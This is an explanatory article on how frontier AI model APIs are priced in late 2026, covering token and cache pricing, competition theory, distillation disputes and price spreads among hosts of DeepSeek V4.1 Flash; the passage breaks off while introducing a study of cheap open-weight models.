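# Price competition in frontier AI model APIs: commodity pricing and the gap between model tiers

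## How access to AI models is sold and priced

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems on sale at a given time. Most are large language models, which take in text, and often images and sound, and generate text, including computer code. The companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, sell access in two main ways. Individuals and office workers usually pay a monthly subscription for an app. Businesses that want a model inside their own software mostly use an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends a request over the internet to the model, which runs on the seller's computers and returns an answer. The seller charges for what each request uses. Price competition is much easier to observe in API sales than in subscriptions because API sellers publish a price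 per unit and change it in public.

### Tokens and their three prices

Sellers quote prices per million tokens. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page defines a token as the smallest unit of text that the model recognizes, such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Long words break into several tokens, and the *Model Pricing* page for Kimi, Moonshot's brand, gives "antidisestablishmentarianism" as an example. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic's *Pricing* page equates one token with about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or several long novels. The count varies with the language and the kind of text, and developers do not all split text in the same way, so a million tokens from one company is only roughly the same quantity as a million from another.

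Each model has a price for input, a price for output and a price for cache reads. Input is everything the customer sends, including the question, the instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. Output is everything the model generates, including the reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* page lists this reasoning at the same rate as the answer, so a customer who receives a one-line reply can be billed for several pages of output.

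Output costs more than input, usually five times as much, mostly because it occupies the hardware for longer. A model can process a long stretch of input in parallel, but it produces output one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before. DeepSeek designed its current model, V4.1 Flash, around this difference. The model has 552 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but only 8 billion are active while it reads input and 16 billion while it writes output, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (Liu, 2026). DeepSeek charges four times as much for output as for input.

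Nothing carries over from one request to the next, so a program that holds a conversation has to resend all of it at every turn, and most of the text is the same as last time. The seller can store the results of the earlier computation in a cache. In a cache read, it loads those results instead of repeating the work, and the customer pays a fraction of the input price for the repeated text. Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price on most of its models and a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5. Putting text into the cache costs 1.25 times the input price to keep it for five minutes and twice the input price to keep it for an hour. A customer saves money after reusing the text once on the five-minute terms or twice on the one-hour terms.

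Cache reads account for most of the bill for some customers. An agent, a program in which a model works through a job in many steps, rereads its whole history at each step, and cache reads make up nearly all the tokens it uses, as Woolf (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

To get the total, OpenAI multiplies the number of tokens of each kind by its rate and adds up the results, and the other sellers do much the same. Anthropic works through a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5, an older model priced at $5 for input and $25 for output. The session uses 50,000 input tokens, which cost 25 cents, and 15,000 output tokens, which cost 37.5 cents. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the input costs 7 cents instead of 25 and the token bill drops from 62.5 cents to 44.5. (Anthropic adds 8 cents for an hour of running time, and the example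 ignores the cost of filling the cache.)

These are all list prices for standard service, and many customers pay something else. Sellers charge less for work that can wait and more for faster answers or for processing in a particular region. Anthropic negotiates discounts for large customers case by case, and Google Cloud gives discounts to customers who commit to a level of spending. For a large buyer, the standard list price is best read as a maximum. Customers may also pay for more than tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, both charge $10 per thousand web searches, on top of the tokens that the search results use.

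### Closed models, open-weight models and the companies that sell them

Who can sell a model depends on who has its parameters, also called weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them secret, so only the developer and the partners it licenses can offer the model. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models are all closed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters for anyone to download. DeepSeek did this with V4.1 Flash in September 2026, under a licence that allows commercial use (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, VentureBeat). The files are free, but anyone who runs the model must still pay for hardware. Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells access to such models, says running V4.1 Flash practically requires at least a server with eight GPUs, the specialized chips that do most AI computing. Moonshot's Kimi K3, also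 open-weight, is about five times larger than V4.1 Flash.

Developers sell their own models directly, and cloud companies, which rent out computing power, also resell other developers' models. Claude Fable 5.2, the most capable model that Anthropic sells to the general public, is available from Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. In some of these arrangements, the cloud company runs the service and bills the customer. In others, Anthropic runs the service and charges its own rates, and the cloud company's marketplace only handles the billing. Google is both a developer and a reseller, since it sells Claude as well as its own Gemini models.

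Different companies may sell the same model at the same price. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (MapleHill Labs, 2026) compared eight offers of OpenAI's top model from three companies on November 18, the day after the model's release. OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft all charged $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.40 for cache reads. The other five offers cost more and provided faster service or processing in the United States or Europe. Matching prices are roughly what one would expect for a closed model, because Amazon and Microsoft can sell it only with OpenAI's consent, and no outsider can obtain the weights and undercut all three.

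Independent hosts can also sell access to open-weight models. They download the weights and run them on hardware they own or rent, without needing a deal with the developer. One such host, Doubleword, lists immediate answers on its *Kimi K3* page at $3 per million input tokens, $15 for output and $0.30 for cache reads. Moonshot, the model's developer, charged the same prices in July 2026. Doubleword is cheaper for work that can wait up to 24 hours, at $1.50 per million input tokens. Moonshot sells delayed processing at 60% of its standard price, which is $1.80 at the July rate. One host is thin evidence about open-weight models in general, but it shows that a rival selling the same model does not necessarily charge less.

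Gateways act as intermediaries between all these sellers and the buyer. A gateway such as OpenRouter gives access to many models and hosts through one interface, so a customer can switch models by changing a short piece of text in the request, as Woolf notes.

### Cost, markup and commodities

Judging whether any of these prices is high or low requires distinguishing fixed costs from marginal costs. A fixed cost does not depend on how much the company sells. The largest fixed costs here are research and training, since a developer spends the same amount to train a model whether customers send it one request or a billion. Marginal cost is the extra cost of supplying one more unit, such as running the finished model for another million tokens. It consists largely of chip time and electricity.

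Markup is the part of the price that exceeds marginal cost, as a share of the price:

markup = (price − marginal cost) ÷ price

In an invented example, a company charges $8 for a million tokens that cost it $2 to process. The $6 markup, 75% of the price, goes toward training, research, salaries and profit. If the price fell to $2, the markup would be zero, and the company would cover the cost of answering requests but recover none of what it had spent on creating the model.

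A commodity is a good that buyers treat as the same whoever sells it, so sellers compete mainly on price. For example, a car runs equally well on regular petrol from either of two neighbouring stations, so drivers will mostly choose the cheaper one.

It is debatable whether access to AI models is a commodity in this sense. Woolf thinks that "models have become more of a commodity" because users struggle to tell new ones apart and can try another with almost no effort. But AI models differ in price by a factor of fifty or more, unlike petrol stations at the same crossroads.

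### List prices in late 2026

The table shows standard rates in US dollars per million tokens, without regional surcharges, for models on sale at the start of December 2026. The last column lists the source of each figure and when it applied.

| Model | Weights | Input | Output | Cache read | Source and date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.20 | Anthropic, November |
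| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.40 | OpenAI, November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | Anthropic, October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | closed | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | Google Cloud, December |
| Gemini 4 Neon | closed | $3.00 | $15.00 | $0.15 | Google Cloud, December |
| Kimi K3 | open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $0.30 | Kimi, July |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | closed | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 | OpenAI, November |
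| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | closed | $1.50 | $7.50 | $0.075 | Google Cloud, December |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak hours | open | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.006 | Franzen, September |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | open | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.003 | Franzen, September |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | OpenAI, September |

Google's price for Carbon and Argon doubled on December 1, when a promotion ended. In November, OpenAI still offered Luna at $0.05 and $0.25 under a scheme that halves the standard rate, so Luna's price seems not to have changed since September. DeepSeek (2026) released an updated V4.1 Flash on October 17, and Yotta Labs reports that the price stayed the same. DeepSeek's peak hours, set in UTC, correspond to the working day in Beijing, Monday to Friday, with a break for lunch.

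DeepSeek's larger model, V4 Pro, is deliberately omitted. Liu reports that DeepSeek announced that from September 14 it would send V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash and charge the Flash price until a V4.1 Pro is released. Moonshot sells a newer model, K3.1 Pro, alongside K3.

Open-weight models are not always cheaper than closed ones. Luna, which is closed, has the lowest input and output prices, below even DeepSeek's off-peak rates, although DeepSeek's cache reads cost less than a third of Luna's. Kimi K3, which any company with enough hardware may run, costs 50% more than the closed GPT-6.2 Sol. Models with the same headline price can also differ in what customers pay. Fable 5.2 and Astra both cost $8 for input and $40 for output, but cache reads cost twice as much on Astra, a difference that users of agents would notice.

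The widest price gap in the table is between two OpenAI models, Astra and Luna. Astra costs 80 times as much as Luna for both input and output. At these rates, the coding session described earlier, with 50,000 input tokens, 15,000 output tokens and no cached tokens, would cost $1.00 on Astra and about 1.25 cents on Luna. Cache reads cost 40 times as much on Astra, so the gap is smaller for agents but still large. Anthropic's range is much narrower, with Fable 5.2 costing eight times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic listed in October at $1 for input and $5 for output.

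The price list alone doesn't show whether competition pushes the price of a model down to the marginal cost of serving it, as it tends to do with a commodity. It also doesn't show why the gap between Astra and Luna persists when the same company sells both through the same API. If Astra cost OpenAI 80 times as much to run as Luna, OpenAI could be selling both at cost, and the difference in cost would fully explain the gap. If Astra cost only ten times as much, either at least 87.5% of its price would be markup or OpenAI would be selling Luna at a loss.

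## The argument that copied models sell at cost

The main reason to expect AI models to sell at marginal cost is an argument that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1883. Bertrand was criticizing an older theory, by Augustin Cournot, in which companies decide how much to produce and the market then sets the price. If companies set their own prices instead, one that charges slightly less than its rivals can take all their customers. For AI models, the argument has five premises:

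1. Rivals can build a model equivalent to the leader's and serve it at the same cost.
2. Buyers see the models as equivalent.
3. Buyers can switch sellers at no cost.
4. Each seller has enough computing capacity to serve everyone who comes.
5. Sellers do not coordinate their prices.

Suppose two companies sell equivalent models, which cost each of them $2 per million tokens to run, and both charge $8. Customers buy 100 million tokens a day whatever the price, half from each company, so each earns $300 a day above its marginal cost. One company then drops its price to $7.90. All the customers move to it, and its earnings rise to $590. The other company can win everyone back at $7.80 and earn $580. At any price above $2, a seller who undercuts the other slightly takes the whole market and still makes money on each sale, so even with only two sellers the cuts continue until both charge $2. Neither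 then changes its price, because charging $1.99 would lose a cent on every million tokens and charging $2.01 would lose every customer.

If one seller has lower costs, the price falls only as far as the other seller's cost. Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, imagine two providers whose models do a job equally well. One charges 6 cents a token and has costs of 1 cent, and the other charges 7 cents and has costs of 4 cents. A customer choosing between those fixed prices pays 6 cents. If the two competed for the job, the provider with lower costs would cut its price to 4 cents, the least its rival could charge without losing money, and would keep 3 cents a token as profit.

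Rontogiannis and colleagues designed an auction that works this way and tested it on maths and question-answering tasks, using open-weight models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. The price ended up close to the winning provider's cost when another provider had similar costs, and well above it when one provider had much lower costs than the rest. If only one provider seems to meet the customer's minimum quality, it has no qualified rival to push the price down, and the auction pays it a preset maximum.

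### Who expects models to become a commodity

*AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) compares AI models to steel. In the 1960s, small mills with cheap equipment started making rebar, the lowest grade of steel, and the big steelmakers gave up that business because its margins were poor. The small mills then moved into better products, one after another, and one of them eventually became the largest American steelmaker. Dubach expects cheap models to move upmarket in the same way, because in most uses one model can replace another and switching takes two lines of code.

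Dubach also quotes David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia, who wrote that competition nearly always pushes prices down to marginal cost in businesses with high fixed costs and low marginal costs, such as airlines. But Cahn was writing about renting out GPUs, and Dubach extended the argument to models. Cahn also made an exception for monopolies and oligopolies, and a market with a handful of frontier developers might well be an oligopoly.

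The handful of frontier developers may be growing. In July 2026, Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot all released cheap, competitive models within eight days. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* suggested that there could eventually be six or more frontier developers instead of two or three. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, "commoditizes frontier models" because for 98% of customers a quality difference of 1 to 2% isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more. That price ratio looks too high, because 10 to 20 times K3's July price would be $30 to $60 per million input tokens, and Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to the model DW compared with K3, costs $8.

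In the same month, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis took the opposite view in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*. They credit Anthropic with pricing power and expect it to spend its profits on new models that extend its lead over both closed and open-weight competitors. Dubach's own article gives some support to this position. Amazon's cloud business has cut its prices 134 times since 2006 and still reached a record operating margin of 39.5% in early 2025, so a long run of price cuts doesn't prove that markups are disappearing. Dubach thinks the cloud business is a special case because its customers find it expensive to leave.

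Many of these people have a financial interest in whether models become a commodity. Sequoia invests in technology companies, and SemiAnalysis sells research to investors, who were then waiting for Anthropic's shares to go on sale. Big Technology quotes Gavin Baker, who manages the investment firm Atreides, as saying that lower margins for model developers are good for power, chip, cloud and software companies. Investors in those companies therefore have a reason to hope that models become a commodity, while investors in model developers have the opposite incentive.

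### Copying by download, distillation and rediscovery

The easiest way to obtain an equivalent model is to download it. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports that DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Every host that runs those files sells the same model, so the premise that rivals can match the product is true for open-weight models. But this depends on the developer choosing to publish the weights. ChinaTalk describes a recent trend among Chinese developers away from publishing, and the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI are closed.

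Distillation works on closed models too. A developer sends questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It pays for each answer once and can train on it as often as it likes. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to improve one of Alibaba's models.

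The answers are cheap compared with the research behind them. Ten billion output tokens, a very large collection, would cost $400,000 at Fable 5.2's list price. The developer still has to pay to train its own model, but it saves part of the cost of discovering how to make a model behave that way.

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models on an "industrial scale". According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 US models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi models. The agencies also said in their advisory that DeepSeek's widely quoted training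 cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of distilled data, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the allegations had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a common and neutral technique and said that US companies extensively distil Chinese models (translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, so the dispute is about whether the accused companies broke the sellers' terms, and on what scale.

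The ministry had offered a more specific defence in July, after the accusations about Kimi K3. Its statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, pointed to the very short interval between the release of US and Chinese models. A short interval leaves little time to collect answers from the newest US model and train on them, but it doesn't rule out distilling earlier US models. Most of the 18 models on the US list would have been older than Fable 5.

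How much distillation has helped Chinese models matters more for prices than who is right about the rules. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, as AsiaOne also reports.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives some support to the second account. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens. Ten billion distilled tokens would be 0.03% of that, though they could still matter, because a worked solution to a hard problem teaches a model more than an ordinary web page does. DeepSeek also redesigned how the model handles long texts, and it could hardly have got that design from Claude's or GPT's answers. With a million tokens of input, V4 Pro uses 27% of the computation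 per token that its predecessor used.

The remaining way to match a leader is rediscovery, in which other developers solve the same problems themselves, often helped by published research and by knowing that a solution exists. Rediscovery is slow and expensive, but the leader can't stop it by guarding its weights or blocking suspicious accounts. If it were the main way competitors caught up, measures against distillation would delay copies but not prevent them.

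None of these methods lets a rival match a leading closed model on the day it comes out. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that V4 Pro at its highest reasoning setting trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", based on standard reasoning tests where it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but scored slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

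Outside observers thought DeepSeek had understated its lag. ChinaTalk said the lag "feels further", and the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cited estimates of about seven months and suggested that the gap might be widening. Three months later Kimi K3 rivalled Fable 5 on key benchmarks, according to DW, so the lag evidently varies from one model to the next. It also depends on the measure used, since a rival can catch up on published tests before it does on a company's real work.

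The lag could grow if the US developers get better at preventing distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that companies relying on distillation would struggle as detection improved. The agencies suggested secretly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, but The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. A seller that charges extra for quality has good reason to avoid giving customers worse answers.

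### How much a leader can charge

A rival that is a few months behind still limits the leader's price. Suppose that a million tokens from the leader are worth v<sub>L</sub> to a buyer, that a million tokens from the rival are worth v<sub>R</sub>, and that the two charge p<sub>L</sub> and p<sub>R</sub>. The buyer prefers the leader as long as v<sub>L</sub> − p<sub>L</sub> is greater than v<sub>R</sub> − p<sub>R</sub>. Rearranging gives the leader's price ceiling:

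p<sub>L</sub> < p<sub>R</sub> + (v<sub>L</sub> − v<sub>R</sub>)

The leader can charge at most the rival's price plus what the quality gap is worth to the buyer. If the rival charges $2 per million tokens and the buyer would gain $6 more from a million of the leader's tokens, the leader can charge up to $8. The leader's marginal cost determines the lowest price it would want to accept but doesn't affect this maximum.

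The gap between models has to be measured in money, and a small difference in test scores can be worth a lot. Suppose the leader's model fails on 2% of a company's tasks and the rival's on 4%, and each failure costs $50 to fix. The leader's model then saves the company an average of $1 per task. If a task takes 100,000 tokens, that is $10 per million tokens, so a company that could buy the rival's model for $1 per million would pay up to $11 for the leader's. A second company, whose failures cost only 50 cents each to fix, would pay at most $1.10. Graylin's claim about 98% of customers amounts to a guess that nearly all of them are like the second company.

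A company with several rivals can charge no more than the lowest price ceiling any of them sets. DeepSeek may be months behind Anthropic, but OpenAI isn't, and a buyer who considers Fable 5.2 and Astra equally good won't pay more for one than for the other. Competition between the leaders can therefore eliminate the premium they could charge for their shared lead, even if no Chinese company ever catches up.

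A lead also lasts only until a rival's next model is as good as the leader's current one. The price ceiling in the first example then falls from $8 to $2, and the leader can cut its price, lose the customers or release a better model. A better model restores the quality gap, but the old one still has to sell at the rival's price. To keep charging $8, the leader has to release better models at least as fast as its rivals can match them.

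### Sellers with limited capacity

Bertrand's argument also requires that the seller who cuts its price can serve every customer who wants to buy from it. In 1983, the economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman examined what happens when sellers must build capacity before they set prices. In a simple case, customers buy Q million tokens an hour at a price of P dollars per million, where Q = 100 − 10P. Two companies sell identical models at a marginal cost of $1 per million tokens, and each has enough chips for 30 million tokens an hour.

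At a price of $1, customers would want 90 million tokens an hour, but the two companies together can supply only 60 million. Some customers willing to pay more would go without. At $4, customers would want exactly 60 million, since 100 − 10 × 4 = 60.

Neither company can do better by moving away from $4. A company that charges less already has all the customers it can serve, so it just earns less on each sale. A company that charges more gets the customers its rival has no room for, which is 70 − 10P million tokens an hour. The table shows what one company earns if the other stays at $4:

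| Price | Tokens sold per hour (millions) | Earnings above marginal cost |
|---|---|---|
| $3.90 | 30 | $87.00 |
| $4.00 | 30 | $90.00 |
| $4.50 | 25 | $87.50 |
| $5.00 | 20 | $80.00 |

Both companies stay at $4, of which $3, or 75%, is markup, even though their models are identical, their customers switch freely and they don't coordinate. This result assumes that the cheaper seller first serves the customers who value the tokens most. If it serves customers at random instead, the other company can earn about $101 by charging $5.50, so $4 is no longer stable and the companies have a reason to raise prices.

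Bertrand's result would hold again only if each company had capacity for 90 million tokens an hour, enough to serve the whole market at cost. At some capacities in between, no price is stable. With 45 million each, the two could just meet demand at $1, but either could then raise its price to $3.25 and still sell 22.5 million tokens to customers its rival couldn't serve.

Kreps and Scheinkman showed that sellers who foresee this have little reason to build so much capacity. In the example, a company that expanded beyond 30 million tokens of capacity would earn no more, even if the extra chips were free, because the added supply would push the price down. Since chips are expensive, the companies would in practice build less, and the price would be higher. A high price for a model that several companies sell may therefore reflect scarce computing capacity rather than the model's quality.

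### Who pays for training if prices fall to cost

A developer recovers its training costs through its margin on the tokens it sells. At a margin of $1 per million tokens, a training run that costs $1 billion pays for itself after a quadrillion tokens. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gateway OpenRouter handled 27 trillion tokens a week in March 2026, up from 0.4 trillion in December 2024. At the March rate, OpenRouter would take about 37 weeks to handle a quadrillion tokens across all models. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's API use, so a large developer could sell that much. But a developer that sells at cost has no margin, so it can't recover its training costs at any volume.

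The need to recover training costs does not prove that prices can't fall to marginal cost. Once a model exists, the training money has been spent whether or not anyone buys tokens, and a seller with idle chips still gains from any customer who pays more than marginal cost. But developers who expected such prices would have no commercial reason to train the next model, so if new models keep arriving, the market must be covering their training costs in some way.

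Some developers may leave the market until those that remain can charge more. Under Bertrand's assumptions, this happens only when one seller is left, because two are enough to push the price down to cost. If capacity is limited or models differ in quality, having fewer sellers does raise prices. Even so, an industry's profits can stay thin for decades. Dubach reports that the world's airlines earned a net margin of 0.8% between 1945 and 2000.

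A developer's other businesses can also pay for training. Meta and Google can use their models to improve services that make money in other ways, and Dubach argues that Meta published its Llama models to make models a commodity, so that no other company could gain power over its apps. Companies like these can sell tokens at cost indefinitely, which is bad for developers that depend on API sales. Anthropic and OpenAI can similarly draw on revenue from their own products. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, told Big Technology in May that products played a much bigger role for the company than they had a year earlier.

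Copying makes it harder for the leader to recover its development costs because the copier has less to recover. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports the US agencies' complaint that distillation lets Chinese companies close the gap without the high research and development costs of a frontier model. If a copier spends $100 million and the leader spent $1 billion, the copier can break even on a margin of 10 cents at the same sales volume where the leader needs a dollar.

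The leader has to earn back its training costs before the copies arrive. At a margin of $6 per million tokens, it must sell about 167 trillion tokens to recover the cost of a $1 billion training run. DeepSeek estimates its own lag at three to six months. The leader would need to sell 12.8 trillion tokens a week if its lead lasts three months, or 6.4 trillion if it lasts six. Both figures look achievable for a large developer, though $1 billion is only a round number, and a company that spends $5 billion would need to sell five times as much.

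### Coordination between sellers

The remaining premise is that sellers don't coordinate, but they could coordinate without ever talking to each other. In the earlier example, two sellers who both charge $8 earn $300 a day each, or $54,000 over a product life of 180 days. A seller who undercuts earns $590 a day until the other drops its price to cost, after which neither earns anything. Undercutting is more profitable only if the other seller takes more than about three months to respond. Because list prices are public and a rival can change its own within days, both sellers may decide not to undercut.

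High prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. If six companies share the same market, each earns $100 a day at a price of $8, and undercutting is profitable if the others take about a month to react. Secret discounts also make high prices harder to sustain, because rivals can't respond to a price cut they don't know about, and large API customers do negotiate privately.

Fable 5.2 and Astra have the same input and output prices. Anthropic and OpenAI could be avoiding a price war or competing hard for the same customers, so the matching list prices reveal little about how hard the two companies compete. US antitrust law allows a company to match a rival's price on its own initiative, but not by agreement with the rival.

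In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower AI development was an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The alleged agreement concerns the pace of development, not token prices, so the suit is not evidence that the companies have fixed API prices. A real slowdown could even lower the price of top models, since developers outside the agreement would have more time to catch up.

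## Identical models, many sellers and easy switching

Bertrand's argument assumes that buyers see the products as equivalent and can switch sellers at no cost. The API market comes closest to meeting both conditions when many hosts sell the same open-weight model through a gateway that shows their prices side by side and can move a customer's requests between hosts. If prices don't converge among these hosts, they are unlikely to converge between Claude and GPT.

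### One model from fourteen hosts

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a good test because many companies sell it. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks models and the companies that run them, lists 15 offers from 14 hosts. The table below gives nine standard offers from OpenRouter's page for the model in autumn 2026, with prices in dollars per million tokens. Latency is the wait for a response, and speed is the number of output tokens per second. The blended price assumes seven cache-read tokens and two other input tokens for every output token, the mix Artificial Analysis uses.

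| Host | Input | Output | Cache read | Blended | Latency (seconds) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.003 | $0.092 | 0.93 | 76 |
| B | $0.195 | $0.66 | $0.003 | $0.107 | 0.38 | 143 |
| C | $0.18 | $0.72 | $0.0036 | $0.111 | 0.79 | 79 |
| D | $0.2125 | $0.75 | $0.075 | $0.170 | 0.88 | 132 |
| E | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.006 | $0.184 | 1.33 | 50 |
| F | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.006 | $0.184 | 1.60 | 38 |
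| G | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.007 | $0.185 | 0.61 | 234 |
| H | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.03 | $0.201 | 0.39 | 119 |
| I | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.03 | $0.201 | 1.22 | 91 |

Five of the nine hosts charge exactly $0.30 and $1.20, the same as DeepSeek's peak price, so they probably use its list price as a reference. Host A's price after a 50% discount equals DeepSeek's off-peak price. The most expensive offers cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest. Artificial Analysis found a wider spread for an earlier version, V4 Flash 0731, with prices differing by a factor of up to 5.9.

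Faster hosts don't consistently charge more. The five hosts with the same input and output prices range from 38 to 234 tokens per second, and host B beats host F on every measure in the table. Artificial Analysis found that the fastest host of V4 Flash 0731, PrimaLabs, was also among the three cheapest. At another point in the autumn, OpenRouter's page for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash listed two hosts at $0.12 for input and about $0.50 for output, running at 179 and 146 tokens per second, both with 100% uptime. An offer labelled "Fast" on the same page cost more than four times as much and ran at 124 tokens per second.

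The headline prices can also mislead a buyer about which host is cheapest. Suppose an agent sends a million input tokens, 95% of them already in the cache, and gets 10,000 tokens back. It would pay about 9 cents at host D and about 3.3 cents at host E. D is more expensive here, even though its input price is 29% lower, because its cache reads cost 12.5 times as much. Woolf puts the share of an agent's input that comes from the cache at 90 to 100%, depending on the host's infrastructure, and price lists don't include that share. Many sellers have no cache discount. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, an April 2026 post by the price index publisher a7om, reported that only about one in five of the 1,752 products it tracked had one.

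Hosts may also run the model at different numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each parameter. Using four bits instead of eight halves the memory the parameters need and makes the model cheaper to run, but the rounding can change its answers. LLM Gateway, a smaller gateway, shows the precision on its page for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, where a 4-bit offer costs $0.10 for input and an 8-bit offer normally costs $0.20, though a promotion had cut the 8-bit price to $0.10. Both accept about a million tokens of context (the text the model can take in at once). Precision may explain the difference in normal prices, but two offers are too few to establish that.

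Hosts may even serve different weights under the same model name. According to LLM Reference's entry for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek moved its own API to the updated version on October 17 while other hosts were still serving the September weights. The setup guide from vLLM, a popular program for running models, gives DeepSeek's own test results for both versions. The update raised the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, from 31.2 to 42.3 and shortened the model's outputs. A buyer comparing hosts by model name alone could therefore miss a substantial difference in quality.

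A host's uptime matters less to customers who buy through a gateway than to those who buy directly from a single host. When a host returns an error, the gateway OpenRouter sends the request to the next-best one, so the customer needs only one working host.

Host F may have advantages over host B that the table leaves out, such as its location or how it handles customers' data. It may also have hardly any customers, since a host can list a price that few people pay. OpenRouter's page for the April version of V4 Flash gives each host's share of the tokens, and some offers had less than half a percent. One of these had an effective input price of only $0.0475, but it was a "flex" offer, a lower-priced service that customers have to request.

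### How much business a price cut brings

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of competition across all the models on OpenRouter. It found that different sellers charged almost the same price for closed models, but for open-weight models the standard deviation of hosts' prices was as much as 1.7 times the average price. Of the service measures it checked, only speed had a statistically significant relationship with price.

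V4.1 Flash has unusually many sellers. Publishing a model's weights allows hosts to compete, but most open-weight models don't attract competing hosts. In the month to December 6, 2025, 137 open-weight models on OpenRouter had a single host, 32 had two, and only 14 had ten or more.

Where several hosts did compete, Demirer and colleagues estimated how much use a host gained by charging less. They compared hosts of the same model on the same day, so differences between models could not affect the result. A 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens. At that rate, a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens, whereas in Bertrand's model it would win every customer.

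A seller that maximizes profit sets its markup, as a share of the price, at one divided by the elasticity. An elasticity of 1.11 would therefore give these hosts a markup of 90%, which is hard to believe in a business that had grown from 27 companies to 90 in about a year. The estimate probably captures how buyers react within days, and they may react much more over several months. It also partly reflects OpenRouter's routing software, which factors in price when choosing a host for customers who haven't named one.

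Limited capacity may be another reason why the cheapest host doesn't take the whole market. Demirer and colleagues found that faster service went with slightly lower use, even though customers' preference for speed should produce the opposite. They think this is because hosts slow down when they are busy. The effect was not statistically significant, but it fits Kreps and Scheinkman's argument that a seller without spare capacity gains little by undercutting its rivals.

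Buyers respond to price, but much less than they would for a pure commodity. Differences in speed, caching, precision and version explain some of the spread in prices. Offers that are worse on every visible measure still persist, which suggests that some buyers either don't compare hosts or care about something the gateway doesn't show.

### Cheap open-weight models that few people used

On a gateway, switching models takes no more effort than switching hosts, but the models may differ in quality. To find cases where that difference couldn't explain the buyer's choice, Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, combined OpenRouter data on prices and usage with scores from two benchmarking services. They looked for closed models that were more expensive and scored lower than an available open-weight model.

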